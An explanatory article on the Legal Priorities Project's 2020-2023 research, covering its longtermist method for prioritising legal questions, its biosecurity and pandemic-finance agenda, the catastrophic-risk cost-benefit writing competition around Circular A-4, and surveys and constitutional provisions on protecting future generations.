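# The Legal Priorities Project's work on biosecurity and future generations, 2020 to 2023

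## What the Legal Priorities Project was and how it chose its subjects

The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) was a small non-profit research group that asked which legal questions matter most for the long-term future, then worked on some of them. It began among researchers at Harvard Law School and went public in August 2020. Over the next three years it published on artificial intelligence (AI), on biological risk and how to estimate the cost of catastrophes, and on how law could protect people not yet born. It later dropped every subject except AI and became the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). LPP presented itself as part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. Much of its early money came from that movement, as did its habit of ranking problems before working on them.

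### Founders and dates

Christoph Winter led the group. He was a legal scholar at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, and also held a position at Harvard. The other founders were Eric Martínez of MIT, Cullen O'Keefe of the AI company OpenAI, and Jonas Schuett of Goethe University Frankfurt.

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project dates from 2018, the working group from 2019 and the public organisation from August 2020, so accounts of when it started differ. In the post that announced it on 30 August 2020, the project traced the idea to the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018. It had by then raised two rounds of funding, registered as a US charity, held a seminar at Harvard Law School and organised a summer research fellowship. *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, a page about LawAI, the project's successor, says the founders met and launched the project at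 Harvard in 2019. The project's annual report for 2022 puts its "inception" in late 2019, and the EA Forum's short reference entry, *Legal Priorities Project*, gives 2020.

When LPP launched, its founders were considering setting up a centre or institute at a leading American or British law school within two years. At the end of 2022 LPP was still independent, and its staff all worked remotely.

### From future people to a duty on legal scholars

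The founders chose their subjects on the basis of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that a person's welfare counts the same whenever that person lives, and that if humanity lasts, future people could outnumber people alive today by thousands or millions to one. Future people's combined interests would then be enormous.

The next step in the argument is that people alive today can decide whether those future lives happen at all. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. In LPP's research agenda, a book-length list of legal research questions published in January 2021, Winter, Schuett and colleagues named engineered pandemics, advanced AI and runaway climate change as possible existential risks. They added that present political and economic systems do not represent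 future people's interests, and concluded that the law needs fundamental change.

The difficulty is clearest in standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. Courts normally hear a claim only from someone with a sufficient stake in it, and people who do not yet exist cannot show an injury or instruct a lawyer. They also cannot vote. In a 2021 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project*, Winter gave this as a reason to look at the courts, because judges in liberal democracies often have the job of protecting people who have no say in elections.

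The last step is that, because some risks are far larger than others and a scholar can write only so many papers, the choice of question may matter as much as the quality of the answer. Winter told Hear This Idea that this step does not depend on longtermism, because scholars with other values can also rank questions, though they should be explicit about how, why and on what assumptions they do so. Winter also explained that LPP looked for the biggest problems in the world and asked what law could do about them, rather than looking for the biggest problems within law.

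Each step has its critics. Longtermists themselves differ widely on the size of the danger. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. Bliss (2024), in *Existential Advocacy*, a study of the movement's lawyers, points out that William MacAskill suggested a figure probably below one per cent. A longtermist who accepts the claim about numbers would find even one per cent alarming. Bliss also records the complaint that the movement draws attention away from present injustice.

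Shulman and Thornley raise a more damaging objection in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, even though they want governments to spend more on preventing catastrophe. They argue that the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would also justify reducing existential risk when doing so demands extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so democratic governments cannot use it to guide policy. They rest their own case on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares a rule's expected costs and benefits. If they are right, LPP could keep most of its list of subjects but would need a different argument for legislators.

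However large a risk is, a lawyer has reason to write about it only if legal research can change its probability. LPP's method therefore also had to consider whether legal research could do that.

### How LPP ranked problems

LPP did "meta-level" research on which problems legal scholars should take up, and "object-level" legal research on those problems. Bliss calls the resulting style of advocacy the "priorities methodology", which uses formal procedures to select goals and strategies and deliberately tries to reduce cognitive bias. Bliss's study is the best description of the group at work because it draws on 53 interviews and close access to LPP. Bliss was also partly an insider, having spent a year in residence at LPP as a senior research fellow, and LPP counted the article among its own papers.

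The agenda's third chapter covers method. *Legal Research Priorities in Climate Change*, a discussion paper by Condon, Winter and Schuett from the same project, summarizes the criteria as three sets of questions to ask about a subject.

The first set is standard in effective altruism and covers whether a problem is important, tractable (whether anyone can make headway on it) and neglected. The second covers whether legal research could affect the far future by reducing the risk of extinction, changing the long-run trajectory of civilisation or speeding up progress. The third is an open list of ten secondary criteria. Among other things, a good question should lead to concrete solutions, have practical implications, open up further research and not depend on one jurisdiction. It should also allow for uncertainty about both facts and values, to avoid locking in mistakes. Condon and colleagues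 favour exploratory questions when uncertainty is high and concrete ones when urgency is high. They want both kinds for problems that are highly uncertain and urgent, and give climate change, AI and pandemics as examples.

Engineered pandemics are a good case for applying these tests, because the agenda's chapter on biology has material for most of them. On importance, Ord put the chance that an engineered pandemic causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at 1 in 30, against 1 in 10,000 for a natural one. In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on catastrophic risk, participants' median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. Winter, Schuett and their co-authors cite both sets of figures but warn against relying on them, and Ord claimed only that his had the right order of magnitude. The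 two sets only weakly confirm each other, since both came from the same small research community, but they agree on the ranking. Engineered pathogens are 40 times as dangerous as natural ones by the survey's estimates and about 330 times as dangerous by Ord's, and the agenda gives this ranking as the reason for concentrating on risks of human origin.

It is harder to show that biosecurity is neglected. Several research groups and funders had already named it a global priority, and both scientists and lawyers had written a good deal on how to govern synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms and their parts. But Winter, Schuett and their co-authors found that little of this writing looked to the far future, and that hardly any of it compared how countries regulate laboratory safety, let alone assessed which rules work.

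The project was hopeful but cautious about the tractability of biosecurity work. It thought COVID-19 might have created an opportunity to change the law, but the opportunity could be brief, governments might consider only natural outbreaks, and immediate needs might crowd out everything else.

The second set of questions is easy to answer for biosecurity, since preventing a pandemic that could end humanity is extinction risk mitigation by definition. Biosecurity also fits the secondary criteria fairly well. Pathogens cross borders, so the answers are not tied to one legal system. The chapter mixes concrete questions, such as what laboratories could learn from how airlines report accidents, with exploratory ones, such as how law can adapt as synthetic biology tools become cheaper and spread beyond trained professionals.

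The subject therefore meets the criteria, but many others might too. The criteria have no fixed weights or passing score, and Condon and colleagues say that the secondary ones may count for more in one area of law than in another. The method makes people show their reasoning, which was Winter's main demand, but it does not produce a ranking by itself, as the history of LPP's own list shows.

### How the list of subjects moved

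When it launched, the Legal Priorities Project named four areas and promised a research agenda for December 2020. The agenda, *Legal priorities research* (Winter, 2021), came out a month late and covered a different set of four areas. It has three parts. The first argues for prioritisation and sets out the philosophy and method, the second covers the main areas, and the third covers two "cause areas for further engagement", which the project considered promising but had not yet compared closely with the others.

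| Subject | Launch, August 2020 | Agenda, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Main area | Main area |
| Synthetic biology | Main area | Main area, with other biological risks |
| Institutional design | Main area | Main area |
| Extreme climate change | Main area | No chapter |
| Meta-research | A level of research, not an area | Main area |
| Space governance, animal law | Not on the list | Areas for further engagement |

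In the agenda, "meta-research" meant problems that legal researchers face when they set priorities, such as whether to work on international, comparative or national law. The group had just spent a year on such problems, which probably explains why meta-research was promoted.

The agenda left out climate change, even though Condon and colleagues had assessed climate law against every criterion and found something in its favor under each. They conceded that climate science was well funded but argued that many branches of law, including tax and comparative law, had barely touched the subject. A likely reason for the omission is the size of the risk. Bliss reports that Ord put the existential risk from climate change over the next century at 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI. In 2022, however, LPP listed a new agenda chapter on extreme climate change,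 by Daniel Bertram.

LPP treated nuclear war similarly. A reader of the launch post who asked about it was told that LPP was considering nuclear security, but that it might be less neglected than LPP's other areas. Nuclear war did not get a chapter. The numbers that counted against climate change also put AI first, ahead of biology, two years before LPP began to narrow its work.

### Size and money

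The Legal Priorities Project was small for the range of subjects it covered. In 2022, by its own count, it had the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers in a core team of 6.1; the rest ran events or handled management. The researchers covered AI, biology, international law and future generations, so there was roughly one for each subject. One person, Laurens Prins, carried out the year's main biosecurity project, a survey of experts.

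LPP was constrained by hiring as well as money. It advertised four senior research posts in early 2022, received 79 applications and hired one person, Matthijs Maas, who worked on AI. LPP said most applicants were too new to its priorities. Its five-member board also leaned towards AI. O'Keefe and Jade Leung worked at OpenAI, and Schuett had moved to the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

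LPP spent about $1.1 million in 2022 and raised about $1.3 million. Its first two rounds of funding came from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, on the advice of Effective Giving, a donor advisory organization. The EA Forum entry on LPP lists later grant announcements by the Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, all close to effective altruism. Of LPP's 14 grant applications between late 2019 and the end of 2022, ten succeeded in full, three succeeded in part, and one was still pending.

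The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) acknowledged that it had relied mainly on large effective altruism funders, some of which had recently cut back, and said that it wanted a broader base of funding. Such funders commonly judge causes by the same three tests of importance, tractability and neglect. A change in how the effective altruism community ranked problems could therefore affect both LPP's reasoning about what to study and its budget.

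For 2022, LPP reported seven peer-reviewed papers accepted for publication. Two were book chapters that Maas had mostly worked on before joining. LPP judged its output "much higher" than that of typical legal research groups of its size, but it based that comparison on its own experience and gave no figures for other groups.

The other measure of output is the working paper series, which LPP opened in 2021 on SSRN, an online repository where legal scholars post papers. The series let LPP share research by staff and affiliates with other academics without waiting for law reviews to publish it. It held 18 papers by the end of 2022. Seven of those were new that year, including three winning entries in a writing competition on cost-benefit analysis. LPP introduced the series in 2021 with ten papers, of which five dealt with AI, five dealt with future generations or longtermist reform, and none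 took biological risk as its main subject.

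## Legal work on pandemics, biological risk and the costing of catastrophe

LPP set out most of its thinking on biological risk in the fifth chapter of its research agenda. The chapter lists 18 research projects: eight on preventing the release of a dangerous organism, five on coordinating the response to an outbreak, and five on sharing the benefits and risks of synthetic biology. Like the rest of the agenda, it consists mostly of questions for other scholars rather than findings.

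Winter, Schuett and their co-authors put prevention first, and they concentrated on engineered pathogens mainly because Ord estimated the risk from them at 1 in 30, against 1 in 10,000 for natural ones. That ranking would hold even if Ord's figure for engineered pandemics were ten times too high and his figure for natural ones ten times too low, since the chances would then be 1 in 300 and 1 in 1,000. A more serious problem is that the two figures rest on different kinds of evidence. Humanity has survived natural diseases for its entire history, which suggests that the yearly risk of extinction from them is very low. There is no comparable record for engineered diseases, so the 1 in 30 is little more than an informed judgment.

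How much Ord's numbers matter depends on the project. Disease surveillance, medical supplies and spare hospital capacity help against an outbreak of any origin, so someone who rejects his numbers could still work on pandemic response. But rules on who may do risky research do little against a disease that spreads from wild animals.

### Inspections, lists and emergency money

The Biological Weapons Convention has no mandatory system for checking whether its members comply. Members are supposed to file annual declarations about relevant research, but they face few consequences, if any, when they don't. The Chemical Weapons Convention is much stricter. Its members must destroy the stocks they declare, and one member can demand an inspection of another.

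Part of the difference is technical. A nuclear weapons programme needs large, expensive facilities and material that gives off detectable radiation, while biological work uses ordinary laboratory equipment with many legitimate uses. The convention also creates a legal difficulty by allowing members to hold dangerous agents for protective and other peaceful purposes. An inspector who found such an agent would still have to show what it was for.

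Winter, Schuett and their co-authors therefore asked which measures would most reduce existential risk, even if they could not strictly verify compliance. This question is useful because a regime that misses some violations might still make secret programmes harder to run. But such a regime could also create false confidence. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would not catch cheats. In 2022 the convention's members set up a working group to consider compliance and verification, among other things, but it decides by consensus. As of 2026, the convention still has no binding verification.

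A different problem for national rules is how to describe what they restrict. The US Select Agent Regulations use a list of named organisms and toxins, which two government departments review at least every two years. With a list, researchers know what is restricted and prosecutors know what they have to prove, but a new organism isn't covered until someone adds it. A broad definition can cover new organisms but is harder to enforce. The convention's broad wording leaves so much room for argument that a state may suspect a rival's medical research and start a defensive programme of its own.

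The agenda tentatively proposes sorting research into permitted, prohibited and specially supervised categories, with a regular procedure for moving work between them. This would keep the clarity of a list, but whoever ran the procedure would need to keep up with the science and resist pressure from researchers and security agencies.

American law in 2026 still mixes the two approaches. The select agent list remains in force, while separate policies govern some research according to the results it might produce. The White House ordered a replacement for those policies in May 2025. By September 2026, people in the field were giving feedback on new implementation guidance for high-risk life sciences research, according to the newsletter Pandora Report (2026). A review covered in a July issue of Pandora Report (2026) challenges the use of "gain-of-function", a common label for research that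 gives an organism a new property, to identify research of concern.

Money for pandemic response does the most good in the first weeks of an outbreak, when there are few cases, but funds are often already committed elsewhere, slow to arrive, dependent on private giving or available only as loans that governments do not want. The World Bank tried to solve this with its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which sold bonds whose buyers lost money if an outbreak met fixed conditions. The facility released about $196 million for COVID-19 in April 2020, weeks after the World Health Organization (WHO) had called the outbreak a pandemic. The bank later discontinued the facility.

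It is hard to decide what should trigger a payout. A loose trigger makes the insurance expensive because it pays for outbreaks that would have died out anyway, while a strict one releases money only after containment has probably failed. Winter, Schuett and their co-authors asked which insurance, reinsurance or other financial instruments might work better. Since September 2025, the amended International Health Regulations, the main treaty on the international spread of disease, have provided for a mechanism to coordinate funding. It helps countries find money but does not guarantee a payment when an outbreak begins. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted in May 2025, relies on the same mechanism and is not yet in force.

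WHO members left one hard question in that agreement to a later annex: how countries that share samples of a pathogen should benefit from the resulting vaccines and drugs. LPP's projects on benefits address related questions, such as how patent law could steer research and whether the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, covers genetic data as well as physical samples. These projects have the weakest link to extinction. Winter, Schuett and their co-authors argued that a bad distribution of benefits could permanently waste humanity's potential or allow great suffering, but they considered research on preventing and containing catastrophe more important.

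### Taking biological risk to court

LPP also looked for ways to use existing law, including impact litigation, in which lawyers choose lawsuits to change policy or precedent beyond the case at hand. During a fellowship at LPP in 2021, José Villalobos wrote a report on whether such suits could mitigate existential risk. The report led to a project on biological risk, and Laurens Prins presented a litigation strategy at LPP's 2022 summer institute.

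The Legal Priorities Project took climate litigation as its model, describing it as a "proof of concept" in a call for interviewees. The number of climate cases worldwide had doubled in six years, and 58% of those outside the United States had ended in ways favourable to climate goals. The 58% figure supports only a modest conclusion, because it excludes the United States, where plaintiffs have filed most of the world's climate cases, and measures results in court, which may or may not reduce emissions. Lawyers who want a precedent also tend to pick cases they can win.

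The analogy is weakest on standing, at least in American courts. Many climate plaintiffs can point to damage that has already begun. In 2007 the Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue the US Environmental Protection Agency over greenhouse gases partly because the state was losing coastline. Someone who fears a future pandemic can show only a higher risk, and US federal courts generally require an actual or imminent injury. Some other countries let organisations sue in the public interest, so a biosecurity case would have better prospects there.

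Causation is also harder to prove for pandemics than for climate change. Greenhouse gases accumulate, so a court can hold that a large emitter contributed a share of the harm. A pandemic may start with one event in one place, and the agenda warns that investigators can trace an engineered organism less reliably than a chemical or nuclear weapon. LASST, a group that works on the safety of science and technology, reports that courts have been dismissing COVID-19 claims based on the theory that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan. It warns that some of these opinions could make it much harder to hold anyone accountable for even "grossly irresponsible" pathogen research.

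Timing is the other difficulty. Climate damage builds up over decades, so a judgment today can still prevent much of it. Before a pandemic there is little injury to sue over. Afterwards, a judgment can only compensate victims and deter others, and even that would be impossible if the pandemic caused extinction.

The most useful suits would therefore challenge a government's failure to act in advance. The Dutch Supreme Court set a climate precedent for this in 2019, when it upheld an order to cut emissions because the state had a duty to protect its residents' lives. But the Dutch courts could enforce a numerical target with wide scientific support, and pandemic preparedness has no obvious equivalent. In the United States, such a claim would face a further obstacle. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, notes that federal law lets courts compel action that agencies have unlawfully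 withheld or delayed, but that the burden on plaintiffs is so heavy that the provision is "nearly a dead letter".

Prins's research went beyond litigation. According to the Legal Priorities Project, interviews with biosecurity experts produced a set of risk factors, ten intermediate objectives that could help address them, and a list of the people and bodies whose cooperation would matter. Prins then surveyed experts in science, public health, pharmaceuticals, law, policy and grantmaking, and asked them to rank all three by their potential to reduce biological risk. This design was sensible because it let specialists choose the options before a wider group ranked them. But LPP had looked for its interviewees within effective altruism, which may have narrowed the options.

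LPP's public account omitted the survey's sample size, response rate and results, as well as the ten objectives. LPP said it planned to publish reports on its AI and biosecurity priorities in the second quarter of 2023, although it also described Prins's report as internal. No published biosecurity report has been found. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the experts thought litigation was promising, the question that started the project.

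The group had also planned an experiment that might have helped answer that question. Martínez, Winter and Piotr Bystranowski intended to give real judges identical cases about catastrophic risk but different laws to apply, to see which laws reduced the risk most and how likely judges were to intervene against a government.

### Putting a price on catastrophe

Cost-benefit analysis is a way to influence governments without going to court. Officials convert the effects of a proposed rule into money where they can, and the rule passes if the benefits exceed the costs. In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews these analyses for all significant federal rules. Its instructions to agencies are in Circular A-4.

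In 2022 the Legal Priorities Project announced a competition for proposals to bring catastrophic risk into this process, with $72,500 in planned prize money from the FTX Future Fund. Entrants had to draft wording that the government could adopt. LPP chose the circular because one change to it could affect decisions across many agencies and, it expected, survive changes of administration. President Biden had also created an opportunity for change in January 2021 by asking for reforms to regulatory review that would take account of future generations.

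Discounting shows what was at stake. Economists usually count a future dollar as worth less than a present one, and they convert a loss of L dollars in t years into today's money by dividing it by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 told agencies to use rates of 3% and 7%. Take a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion in 100 years:

| Discount rate | Value today of a $10 trillion loss in 100 years |
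|---|---|
| 0% | $10 trillion |
| 3% | about $520 billion |
| 7% | about $12 billion |

A rule that cut the chance of that loss by one percentage point might cost $1 billion now. At a 3% discount rate, its expected benefit is about $5.2 billion, so it easily passes a cost-benefit test. At 7%, the benefit is about $115 million and the rule fails, although the danger is the same.

Discounting reduces the weight of near-term losses much less. At a 7% rate, the same loss ten years away still counts as about $5 trillion. This helps explain how Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to argue for more spending. LPP discouraged entrants from arguing about the general discount rate because scholars had already debated it extensively. This kept the entries practical, but it also set aside the number that most reduces the weight given to harm to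 distant generations.

Six entries won prizes, according to the Legal Priorities Project's *Announcing the Winners of LPP’s Writing Competition*. The judges were two law professors, Benjamin Eidelson and Arden Rowell, and Rich Theroux, a retired OIRA economist. LPP published three of the winners as working papers. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former LPP summer fellow, won the first prize of $30,000, but the entries were anonymous and LPP's staff did not judge them.

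The published winners disagree about whether officials can put a probability on catastrophe. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, argues that they cannot avoid doing so, because a regulator who does nothing about a new technology is in effect judging the danger too small to justify the cost of acting. It is therefore better to state the estimate and improve it.

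Phillips-Robins therefore rejects the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against extreme threats even when nobody knows how likely they are. Under one strict version, officials must choose the option with the least bad worst case. They would have to refuse a heart drug that would save thousands of lives because of a 0.001% chance that trials had missed a serious long-term harm. This version also doesn't settle cases where both options are dangerous, such as whether to allow pathogen research that might prevent the next pandemic or cause it.

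The argument shows that every decision can be described as a bet, but the estimated odds may still be unreliable, and Phillips-Robins accepts that the numbers can mislead. Pandemics have a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which the few worst events account for most of the deaths, so an average based on past outbreaks may leave out the events that matter most. Very large stakes can also outweigh every other consideration. The legal scholar Richard Posner put the minimum cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, so a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk would be worth at least $600 million. Someone could therefore justify almost any project by claiming that it slightly reduces the risk of extinction.

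The winning essay's remedy is to require a convincing case in words alongside the calculation. Phillips-Robins would add this requirement to Circular A-4, issue non-binding principles telling agencies to keep a register of extreme risks, and have the president order agencies to submit yearly plans for dealing with them.

Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, takes the opposite view, that some risks involve "deep uncertainty", meaning that nobody can attach reliable odds to the outcomes. The 2003 circular told agencies facing such uncertainty to present several scenarios, but did not explain how to construct them or what to do with the results.

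The simplest method Farber reviews is a weighted average of the worst and best plausible outcomes: α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case, where α runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the decision maker's pessimism. In Farber's example, one model predicts $1 billion of harm and another predicts $10 billion. Without any further allowance for risk, an α of 0.8 gives $8.2 billion and an α of 0.3 gives $3.7 billion. A precaution that cost $5 billion and prevented all the harm would therefore be worth taking at an α of 0.8 but not at 0.3.

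An advantage of the method is that it makes the value judgment explicit, so elected officials and the public can debate it. Its weakness is the word "plausible", because someone must still decide which worst case deserves attention. Phillips-Robins makes the good point that any threshold of plausibility is itself a judgment about probability. Farber also describes computer methods that test policies against hundreds or thousands of possible futures to find one that does reasonably well in most of them. He concedes that no single method is generally accepted and wants agencies to explain which one they chose and why.

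Livermore thinks that better methods would achieve little by themselves. OIRA reviews rules that agencies have already decided to propose, but with catastrophic risk the greater danger is that no agency proposes any. Often no agency has clear responsibility, most of the people at risk live abroad or in the future and cannot vote, and officials, like everyone else, tend to ignore small probabilities. Livermore gives the example of an asteroid strike with a one-in-a-million chance each year. No politician has much reason to worry about it, but over 50,000 years the chance is about 5%.

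Livermore proposes a regular Catastrophic Risk Review, in which OIRA would work with other agencies to look for risks that the government could reduce at a justifiable cost. One precedent is the set of public letters OIRA sent under George W. Bush urging agencies to act, one of which helped bring about the labelling of trans fats in food. Livermore admits that these earlier efforts had limited results and may have drawn staff away from better projects. Still, the diagnosis seriously challenges the competition's premise, because even a perfect Circular A-4 would not make an agency start work on pandemic risk. Phillips-Robins partly agrees, so the first-prize essay also calls for yearly plans.

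Congress moved in the same direction in 2022 by passing the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years (RAND, 2024). Senators had introduced the bill before Livermore's essay appeared, so the essay cannot have prompted it.

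LPP warned that timing and coordination problems might limit the competition's effect, but it pursued the subject when the government published a draft of the new circular. In *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) welcomed the draft and asked the government to extend it to catastrophic and existential risks, including those far in the future. They also called for a discount rate of zero for irreversible effects, a subject that competition entrants had been told to avoid. Their comment was one of 4,492 on the draft, according to *Guidance Is Not Enough*.

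The government issued the new circular in November 2023, with a standard discount rate of 2%. At that rate, the $10 trillion loss in the example counts as about $1.4 trillion today. LPP had expected changes to the circular to last because earlier administrations had left it largely alone. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to bring back the 2003 version, with its rates of 3% and 7%.

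## Legal protection and political representation of future generations

In its work on future generations, LPP looked to constitutions, courts and legislatures for protection that would be harder to undo than a change to Circular A-4. In an early project, LPP asked lawyers whether they wanted such protection and whether they thought it was possible.

### The survey of law professors

Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter, both founders of LPP, surveyed 516 legal academics at leading universities in the English-speaking world for *Protecting Future Generations*, the first in LPP's working paper series. According to Harris's summary of the paper, 88.6% of the participants were professors and 80.4% were at least somewhat liberal. Only 9.3% came from Asia and 5.2% from Africa. The results mostly reflect liberal opinion at prominent common-law universities, although the title describes the survey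 as global. Academics already interested in the subject may also have been more likely to reply.

For the central questions in *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Martínez and Winter 2022), participants rated from 0 to 100 how much their country's legal system protects the "rights, interests, and/or well-being" of various groups, and then how much it should. The groups included people alive now, people living at several points in the future, non-human animals and the environment.

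The professors wanted the law to give people living 100 or more years from now over three times as much protection as they thought it currently does, the widest gap for any group. This desired level was about as high as the protection they thought living people already receive. But they also wanted more protection for living people, and wanted it to remain higher than the protection for future people. They therefore stopped well short of the equal weight that longtermists give to future people. Winter acknowledged in the Hear This Idea interview that the professors discounted the future, though far less than they thought the law does.

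Martínez and Winter asked the law professors two questions about their confidence in law, so accounts of the survey give two figures. On the first, 74.5% agreed that there are feasible, predictable legal ways to influence the world 100 or more years ahead. On the second, 72% agreed that law is among the *most* predictable and feasible ways to do so (Harris gives 73%). The second claim is stronger because it compares law with every other means, and law professors may be inclined to favour their own field.

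Martínez and Winter also asked about particular areas of law and about a period of 1,000 years or more. The Environmental Law Institute, an American research organisation, published a review with the detailed results:

| Share agreeing that predictable, feasible mechanisms exist | 100+ years | 1,000+ years |
|---|---|---|
| Law in general | 74.5% | 40.9% |
| Environmental law | 86% | 55% |
| Constitutional law | 82% | 43% |
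| Property law | 78% | 44% |
| International law | 77% | 47% |
| Tort law | 73% | 33% |
| Administrative law | 72% | 37% |
| Contract law | 64% | 33% |
| Criminal law | 63% | 32% |

These answers are inconsistent. Environmental law scored 11.5 points higher than law in general, but anyone who thinks environmental law can influence the distant future must also think that law can. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in nine contradicted themselves. Winter told Hear This Idea that he and Martínez suspected the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a specific claim more likely than a more general claim that it implies. Harris suggests instead that the abstract question led experts to underestimate the law. Under either explanation, a change of wording can move the result by ten points or more.

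The professors' confidence also varied with the danger. For the period beyond 100 years, 84% thought law could have a predictable influence on climate change, 66% on nuclear war, 65% on biological risk and 56% on AI, the danger Ord ranked highest. Winter attributed the difference to people knowing more about limiting climate change than about making advanced AI safe.

### What public approval can show

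Martínez and Winter asked 1,061 American adults the same two questions about protection, in a survey mainly about whether law should protect AI systems that could feel pleasure or pain. Respondents wanted roughly two and a half to three times as much protection for people in the far future as they thought existed, and both liberals and conservatives wanted a large increase.

A later study, *Cross-Cultural Perceptions of Rights for Future Generations* (2025), covered 2,938 laypeople in Australia, Canada, Chile, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants widely favoured giving future people more legal protection, and granting at least some of them legal personhood and standing. The countries are much more varied than in the earlier surveys, but they don't include the poorest countries or the two most populous, India and China.

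Martínez and Winter concluded that legal longtermism has a "democratic mandate". They argued that its supporters should spend less effort persuading people of the principle and more turning it into policy. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Legal Protection for Future Generations* (2023), they added that the surveys are relevant to whether legal longtermism is valid as a theory of law.

The rating questions weaken both conclusions because they did not make participants choose between groups. Each group had its own scale, so a participant could give every group 100. Real lawmaking involves such choices, for example between lower taxes now and a stockpile of vaccines that may go unused for decades. The cross-cultural study partly addresses this problem because it also used lawmaking scenarios in which present and future interests conflicted, and participants put future people first in some of them.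 Those choices are better evidence of commitment than high ratings, but participants still gave up nothing by making them.

Support also depends on the measure. The Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden compared public support for specific measures to protect future generations. Among the more popular were expert councils, lawsuits against governments that neglect future people, and a rule requiring legislators to debate how new laws would affect future generations. People disliked the idea of making future generations pay for policies that benefit them, which is the reasoning behind funding climate policy with public debt.

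Even unanimous approval would not show that law can protect future generations. Martínez and Winter concede that legal scholars may be poor judges of long-term effects, and they suggest putting the questions to forecasters. They also list biases that could distort laws about the far future, such as overvaluing immediate rewards and failing to care more about a problem as it grows. They recommend that legislators design laws and institutions with those biases in mind, but do not say how.

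A sceptical reader commented under their 2022 post that a law needs a clear test of what violates it, and that nobody can write one for "securing the future". The reader expected such laws to remain mission statements and cited Article 20a of the German constitution as an example, but Germany's constitutional court had relied on that article in 2021 when it found part of the country's climate law unconstitutional.

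### Whether future people can already sue

The professors also judged whether existing law offers a reasonable basis for giving various groups standing in at least some cases. 68% said it does for people living up to 100 years from now, and 51% said it does for people living later than that. The second figure is too close to half to establish a majority, since sampling error alone is about four points in a survey of this size. Professors could also answer yes if they could imagine just one case where standing would be justified.

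The claim in Martínez and Winter's paper that no court had yet granted future generations standing is too sweeping. The Environmental Law Institute's review names two supreme courts that had done so. In *Minors Oposa* (1993), the Supreme Court of the Philippines held that children challenging logging licences could sue for themselves and for generations to come. Pakistan's Supreme Court let a seven-year-old's climate case proceed in 2016. The review also lists a Chilean case of 1997 and the first Dutch climate ruling of 2015 as possible examples, depending on how they are interpreted.

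The 2018 Colombian case, which Lawrence and Reder (2025) list in *Representing Future Generations*, is less clear. Twenty-five children and young adults sued over deforestation in the Amazon, and the Supreme Court ordered the government to produce plans to stop it. The court drew on the rights of future generations, but the plaintiffs were alive and had interests of their own. The children in the Philippine case did too, so some lawyers treat that judgment's passage about later generations as unnecessary to the result. In all these cases, living people or existing organisations brought the claim, and no court had to decide a claim that rested on unborn people alone, so a narrower version of the paper's statement is accurate.

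Judicial recognition of future generations has since increased, but inconsistently, according to *Transnational Environmental Law and the Future*. In March 2026 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights was considering whether human rights law protects them against climate harm. Pinto e Netto (2026), in *Resisting the Allure of Future Generations' "Rights"*, argues that future generations cannot hold rights in the present because a court could not identify the holders or say what the rights cover. This is a serious objection to giving them standing, but it has less force against a duty on the state, which living people can ask a court to enforce.

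### Counting constitutions

Many constitutions already contain such duties. Renan Araújo and Leonie Koessler examined every written national constitution, past and present. They reported their results in LPP's working paper series and in a 2022 symposium on longtermism and law at the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog. As of 2021, 81 of 196 constitutions (41%) mentioned future generations. The 196 were those of the United Nations' 193 members, Kosovo, Palestine and Taiwan. The number mentioning future generations began to rise in the early 1990s, about two decades after constitutions began to protect the environment.

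The count works out to 41%, but other writers have misreported it. Martínez and Winter's 2022 post gives "roughly one-third". Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues (2026) give "more than half", citing Araújo and Koessler, in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations*, a report for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA.

A mention can be worth very little. Araújo and Koessler therefore assessed how strong each provision was on paper and used case studies to see what had happened in practice. They found that newer texts tend to speak of "rights", "needs" and "responsibility", where older ones spoke of "liberty" or "prosperity". Most of the mentions concern the environment (62%) or natural resources (35%), and only 22% of the constitutions refer to future generations without tying them to another theme. Averchenkova and colleagues sort the clauses by their likely legal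 force:

| Type of clause | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | Kenya's preamble | May colour how judges read other articles |
| Guiding principle | Malawi's policy on the environment | Steers government, but may not compel it |
| State duty | The Dominican Republic's duty to prevent pollution | Can require action or an explanation |
| Right | Bolivia's right to a healthy environment | Can support a legal challenge |

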